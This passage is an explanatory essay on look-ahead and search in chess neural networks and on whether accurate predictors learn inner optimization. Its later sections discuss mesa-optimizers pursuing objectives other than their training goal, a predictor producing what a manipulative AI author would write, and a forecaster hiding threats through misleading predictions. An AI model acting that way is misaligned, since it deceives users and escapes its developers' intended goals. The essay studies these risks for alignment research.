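| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
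| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

In a mate in five, the winning side makes five moves and the opponent makes four, and a proof that the mate works has to cover every defence. The network has 15 layers and runs once, so the limits on depth would lead us to expect some decline in accuracy as mates get longer. But the decline is gradual, and even at five moves the network is right more than two-thirds of the time. It can find the correct first move without proving the mate, and many of these moves probably resemble ones that worked in the training games.

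### Positions unlike the training games

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, took a 270-million-parameter transformer that learned by behavioural cloning from Ruoss and colleagues' data and tested it on unfamiliar positions. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They then compared the network's moves with those of Stockfish 17:

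| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had to produce legal moves without help, and it nearly always did, even on boards unlike any in its training data. On a separate set of unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece, which must stay where it is to shield the king. It made this mistake in 4 of 342 positions with a pinned piece.

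The network's agreement with Stockfish fell much more sharply. The low figure for shuffled starting positions partly reflects how many good first moves there are, and the 88.8% in the last column is less impressive than it looks because these positions have at most 20 legal moves. The result in the last row is harder to explain this way. Positions with so many white pieces may have many winning moves, but the network's choice was rarely even among Stockfish's top ten.

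Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which begins from shuffled starting positions. It finished last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black, although its training games had a different objective. Stockfish didn't need retraining for Chess960, because it searches from whatever position it is given.

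On Lichess, where its opponents included people, the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so Chess960's unfamiliar starting positions hurt both sides.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well in a single pass might have learned many rules of thumb, or it might work through future moves inside its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this look-ahead in Leela's policy network. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about each one.

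Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates with a rook. The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, such as one with a piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this lowered the probability the network gave to the correct first move.

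In layer 10, the square where the third move would land (the rook's square in the example) had an unusually large effect. Changing it cut the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

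They also found a connection that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It is one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, and switching it off reduced the probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the third move's landing square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they gave it the numbers from an untrained network.

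These tests support the claim that before the network chooses its current move, it already represents the move it will make on its following turn. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that Leela gets right, so the tests don't show that it does this in quiet positions. The tests also followed only the correct line in each puzzle, so they don't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The paper also reports evidence that the network considers more than one line, with large differences between positions.

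Lin and colleagues studied how BT4 handles competing moves by breaking its computation down into features, internal signals that people can often interpret, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each of the network's two highest-rated moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of the combined list. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.6%. Switching off a feature affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

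Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate computations. This is plausible, and the network's design encourages it, because the last step scores each move from the numbers for its starting and landing squares. But computing moves separately is not the same as searching through the replies to each. The method also only approximates the network, and they tried it on only one architecture.

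Lin and colleagues give an example of how such a process can go wrong. White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they removed a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the right move rose to 91.7%. They traced the difference to a feature that detects the pawn. With the pawn there, the network apparently treated the queen as protected and gave too little weight to moving it.

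### When search changes the network's choice

Finding look-ahead in a network isn't enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would choose if its later layers did nothing. In many puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was right but the final output was wrong. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

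The signs of look-ahead also appeared in the forgotten puzzles. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. They tested this by adjusting the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised its score on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some that it had solved before.

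A little search would have corrected most of these errors. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy chose. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it tried the right move more than any other in 99.4% of the puzzles. The forgotten puzzles include only positions where the policy's first choice was wrong, so these results show how often search would correct a known error, not how often it changes a typical move.

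The results for ordinary puzzles suggest that most of the improvement from search comes from its earliest part. Leela's policy solved 88.6% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles, and 400 simulations raised this by 11 percentage points. Scoring each legal move once added 7 of those points. For AlphaZero, the same step added 26 of the 40 points gained from the full search.

Outside puzzles, several moves are often nearly equally good, so the search's exact choice is harder to predict. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network with only 6 million parameters on games in which Leela examined 600 positions per move, and its policy reached 59% accuracy. At that size, doubling the parameters added only about 1.5 percentage points.

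Stockfish's moves don't seem to get much harder to predict when it searches longer. Ruoss and colleagues made four sets of labels by giving Stockfish between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds per move, then trained and tested a separate network on each set. The networks matched Stockfish's choice 62.2%, 62.5%, 62.6% and 63.0% of the time as the searches got longer. If the extra time had often led Stockfish to moves that only a deep search can find, we would expect agreement to fall. The experiment doesn't compare the four sets of labels, though, so it doesn't show how many of Stockfish's choices changed.

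Even rare changes to the chosen move strongly affect the result of a game. Leela with 400 simulations is 566 Elo points stronger than its policy alone, which gives it an expected score of about 96% against the policy. The players who studied the 270-million-parameter transformer's games traced most of its losses against programs to a single tactical mistake.

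## Whether an accurate predictor must itself search or pursue goals

Leela's policy network learned to look a few moves ahead although nobody programmed it to. Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that something similar could happen in a network trained to predict people. If predicting capable agents takes search, the network may learn to search, and it may then pursue goals that nobody gave it.

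The terms in this argument come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer by this definition because only its designer did any searching. A trained model that searches in this way is a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer.

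An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek red things, and in a building with blue doors it would go to red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could produce an inner optimizer. People often optimize, so a model that reasons about people probably needs some machinery for reasoning about optimization, and it could use the same machinery to optimize for itself. They offer this as a possibility. The full inference has four steps:

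1. Some of the outcomes that the predictor has to name are hard to compute.
2. Training rewards the predictor for computing them.
3. The cheapest way to compute them is a general search.
4. A network that runs a general search has goals of its own.

### Text that gives the result first

The results on SAT and one-way functions support the claim that some outcomes are hard to compute, but they don't show that such outcomes are common in what people write.

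The order in which a text presents information also affects how hard it is to predict. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one commenter suggested that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and so would lose badly to Stockfish. Another replied that texts often give a result before the events that led to it. If every game record starts with the result, the model has to predict moves given that result, such as a win for White.

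Suppose that in some position, White's players choose a good move 40% of the time and win 60% of those games. They choose a poor move the other 60% of the time and win 20% of those games. Games where White plays the good move and wins make up 24% of the total, and games where White plays the poor move and wins make up 12%. So if a model is given a record in which White won, it should predict the good move with 67% probability, not 40%. To make this forecast, the model has to judge how much each move helps White, which it wouldn't need to do if it only copied how often people play each move.

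The commenter therefore thought a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play if someone started a game record with "White wins". The example shows why the play would improve, but the poor move still has a one-third probability, so one such adjustment doesn't give perfect play.

The commenter's other example was a text that lists the output of a logic circuit before its inputs. A writer could pick values for x, y and z, evaluate a formula, and print "true" followed by the values. This takes the writer one pass through the formula, but perfectly predicting the first value after "true" requires knowing whether the formula has a solution with x true, so a perfect predictor of such texts would solve SAT. The commenter didn't expect any real model to do this, and blamed the limits of training methods and architectures, not the training objective.

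### A page that writes out its reasoning

Suppose someone factors 8633 on a page by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, writing down each remainder. There are 24 primes to try, since the square root of 8633 is about 92.9. Dividing by 83 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing by 89 leaves 0, so the page ends with "89 × 97". To predict each line, a model needs only the next prime and one division, so the written steps replace one hard prediction with a few dozen easy ones.

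If the page contains only "8633 = 89 × 97", the model has to find 89 without seeing any working. It has to do the divisions in one forward pass, know the answer already or find a shortcut. A network could perhaps do 24 divisions in parallel. For two ten-digit primes, it might need more than 400 million, and nobody would write them all out on a page. Pages with written-out reasoning therefore mostly cover problems that their authors could solve step by step.

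This is relevant to the question Christiano raised in the same discussion of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. We can test this by asking the model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then asking it to predict a person thinking step by step about the same question. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people use them.

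Christiano thought the direct forecast would be better in some ways, because models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He also agreed that a nearly perfect predictor would have to be smart to predict people, and would gain almost nothing from copying their steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so he considered the question empirical.

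If models do their most useful thinking by predicting people's reasoning steps, much of the search happens in text that people can read, and there is less need for training to build a hidden search. But written steps don't always show how a model reached its answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote explanations justifying it. In those cases the model must already have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

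### What a predictor with limited resources learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that GPT models face a harder task than being human. He argued that part of what a human brain does is predict its sensory input, and that without limits on resources, this task is as general and difficult as predicting the internet. His example was a friend who helped analyse the particle collisions that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. That work required a brain that could predict the combined results of enormous numbers of collisions.

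Brains and language models have limited resources, so Kulveit described both as solving a problem of cognitive economy, which is how to reduce prediction error the most with the computation available. We can therefore infer little about what a model will do from what its training objective would reward in principle. Similarly, people's own objective leads some of them to try to predict lottery numbers, but we can't infer much about people from how hard that is.

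Kulveit applied this to several of Yudkowsky's examples:

- Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could guess the next word when someone makes up nonsense words. Kulveit expected a smart but limited mind to spend little effort on this, just as it wouldn't try to predict a list of random numbers.
- Yudkowsky noted that models must predict people's errors. Kulveit replied that a model can often predict systematic errors most simply by imitating the process that causes them, and that predicting random errors is like predicting the lottery.
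- Kulveit agreed that listing the prime factors of large numbers takes superhuman ability, but said this doesn't tell us what a future model will learn.

Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Another commenter defended him, saying the argument doesn't require perfect prediction, only that training keep rewarding better inference after a model reaches human level.

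Kulveit's objection, like Christiano's, is compatible with this, because the hardest abilities may reduce loss very little. Suppose that learning to factor large numbers would reduce loss by 10 bits on one token in ten million, and that a slightly better grasp of grammar would reduce it by 0.01 bits on every token. The better grammar would then reduce average loss 10,000 times as much.

Training also has to be able to reach the new ability through small changes to the network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, so gradient descent may never find it.

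An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how a transformer can learn something simpler instead. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a random 20-node network are connected by a path. On new networks of the same kind, the transformers almost always got every pair of nodes right. On networks made of two separate ten-node chains, they almost never did, and adding layers didn't help. Two layers are enough in principle for these chains, whose paths are at most nine steps long. According to Ye and colleagues, the transformers had learned the link-counting rule described earlier because too many training examples had paths too long for them to handle. If the same happens with text, training on very hard passages could lead a model to guess from surface features instead of searching.

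### When search is worth its cost

Hubinger and colleagues compare two ways to use training effort. Training can tune the model's responses in advance, or it can build a search that the model runs in each new situation. Their simple calculation measures effort by how many times it halves the set of remaining options.

Suppose training has 10,000 units of effort, and building one unit of search into the model takes 1,000 of them. With ten possible situations, tuning alone provides 1,000 units for each. Building search leaves 900 for each and adds 1, for a total of 901. With 5,000 situations, tuning alone provides only 2 units for each, while building search provides 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. The advantage of search over tuning alone therefore grows with the number of situations.

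The calculation assumes that every situation needs completely different behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it makes many questionable assumptions. In text, the same grammar and facts are useful in many situations, so a given amount of tuning improves behaviour in more of them than the calculation implies.

A search method can also be shorter to describe than the answers it finds. For example, a method for solving any maze can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. If training favours simple models, it might therefore produce a general maze solver even from a single maze. But Hubinger and colleagues expect training that favours fast models to discourage search, because a model can apply rules worked out in advance more quickly than it can search. A single forward pass imposes a strict time limit, which a model can partly escape by using a chain of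 thought.

The hardness results weaken the case for a general inner search. Trying every assignment of a formula with 100 variables is as impractical for a network as for any other program. An inner search would help only on problems that are too varied to memorize but small enough to search in the available layers.

A predictor can also give a calibrated forecast instead of searching, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose a model has narrowed a van's next stop to four equally likely addresses, for an expected loss of 2 bits. A search for the shortest tour might identify one of them. If the driver follows the shortest tour only half the time and otherwise picks equally among the other three addresses, the search lowers the expected loss only to about 1.8 bits, however much computing it takes, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the driver.

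A predictor can also rely on memorized patterns instead of search, which works well when new cases resemble old ones. The chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested agreed with Stockfish much less often on unfamiliar boards.

Sometimes a different algorithm makes the search unnecessary. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* reports that transformers learned almost perfectly which nodes are connected in grids, but didn't generalize on separate chains. The paper's explanation is that a network can place the nodes of a grid in a simple space where connections are easy to read off. For example, if a town's streets form a grid and all run one way, either north or east, you can drive from one junction to another exactly when the second is no further south and no further west, so you can check with two comparisons instead of searching the streets.

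Finally, a model that can run other programs can write the problem as a formula and send it to a SAT solver. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar design, in which the learned part provides only the objective and a hand-written program does the optimizing. Search still happens, but in a program whose input people can inspect, though the model still has to state the agent's goal correctly.

### Planning inside language models

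Since 2025, several teams have looked for planning inside language models, often by studying how models write rhyming couplets. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model wrote the second line, an internal signal for "rabbit" was active, and the model ended the line with that word. When the researchers inserted signals for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time and changed the earlier words to fit.

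Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal signal for a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One test was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the signals for words such as "accountant" made the models do worse.

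The couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the signals for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% correct rhymes without interference. But the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to the new sound any better than the original words had, so the model had picked a sound in advance without working backwards from it.

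Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model can contain a signal without using it. They trained simple programs to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break of a couplet, and succeeded with the largest models in three families. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma-2-2B also rhymes by improvising.

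A search has to consider alternatives as well as plan ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of alternatives by measuring how much information different parts of a model's internal state share. In path-finding tasks, the states kept information about correct routes that the model didn't go on to write. This is consistent with weighing several routes, but the paper uses its measure only to compare cases, not as a direct measure of planning.

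These studies show models choosing a target a few words ahead and sometimes keeping other options available. They don't show a model comparing many plans against an objective, as an inner optimizer would. But the models studied are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and larger models in the Qwen family planned more, so stronger models may plan much more.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their loss, which fits Kulveit's argument about economy. They add that training on text may reward planning only weakly, because the text provides "an" even when the model fails to predict it, and the model can then go on to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan.

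### Searching for someone else's goal

Suppose a network learns to search, and uses search to predict both sides of a chess game. On White's turn, it searches for moves that help White, and on Black's turn, for moves that help Black. The network can't have both of these opposing goals. The objective is an input to the search, like the position on the board, and it changes with every move. The network's output depends on which move the player is likely to make. If White is a beginner who tends to miss checkmates, the search may find a checkmate, but the network will still give most of the probability to other moves.

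If Black could see the forecasts, we could tell whether the network was pursuing a win for White or only predicting. A network pursuing a win would forecast harmless moves to hide White's threats, which accurate forecasts would reveal.

Hubinger and colleagues define an inner optimizer's objective as the criterion it uses to choose between its possible outputs. The chess predictor's criterion is how likely the player is to make each move, and it uses White's chances of winning only as evidence about this. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

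The hardness results don't help settle this, because they are about how much computation an answer takes, not what a system does with it. A predictor that can search still carries some risk. If developers later trained the chess network to win as White, it would already have a search for good moves, and might need only to stop switching the objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe this kind of reuse.

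### Predicting the outputs of other AI systems

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a predictor whose only goal is accuracy. It makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

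That exception is the main concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. An exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by programs by 2022. Similarly, a user might ask a predictor for an article from next year that fully solves AI alignment. People are unlikely to write one so soon, so the predictor may assign the highest probability to an AI author, possibly one that wants to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then output what that system would probably write.

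The hardness results offer only partial protection. A predictor that can't match a stronger system's search can't reproduce outputs that depend on that search, just as a weak chess network can't play like Stockfish by predicting its moves. But the paper argues that a rough imitation could still be dangerous. It compares the predictor to a human researcher who tries to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

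The problem also makes the approach least useful when people need it most, because predicting the future is fairly safe if dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist then, but dangerous if they are likely to. The paper therefore proposes asking the predictor for work that people would produce in situations without advanced AI, which requires the predictor to accept the described situation as real.

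The paper suggests that we probably can't reliably keep a model from detecting that it is reading a prompt, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a prompt that claims to come from the distant future might be expected to include the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. The person writing the prompt can't find those factors, but a predictor could check any that appeared by multiplying them. The paper suggests that it is more promising to train models that detect the prompt and still predict what would follow if the described situation were real.
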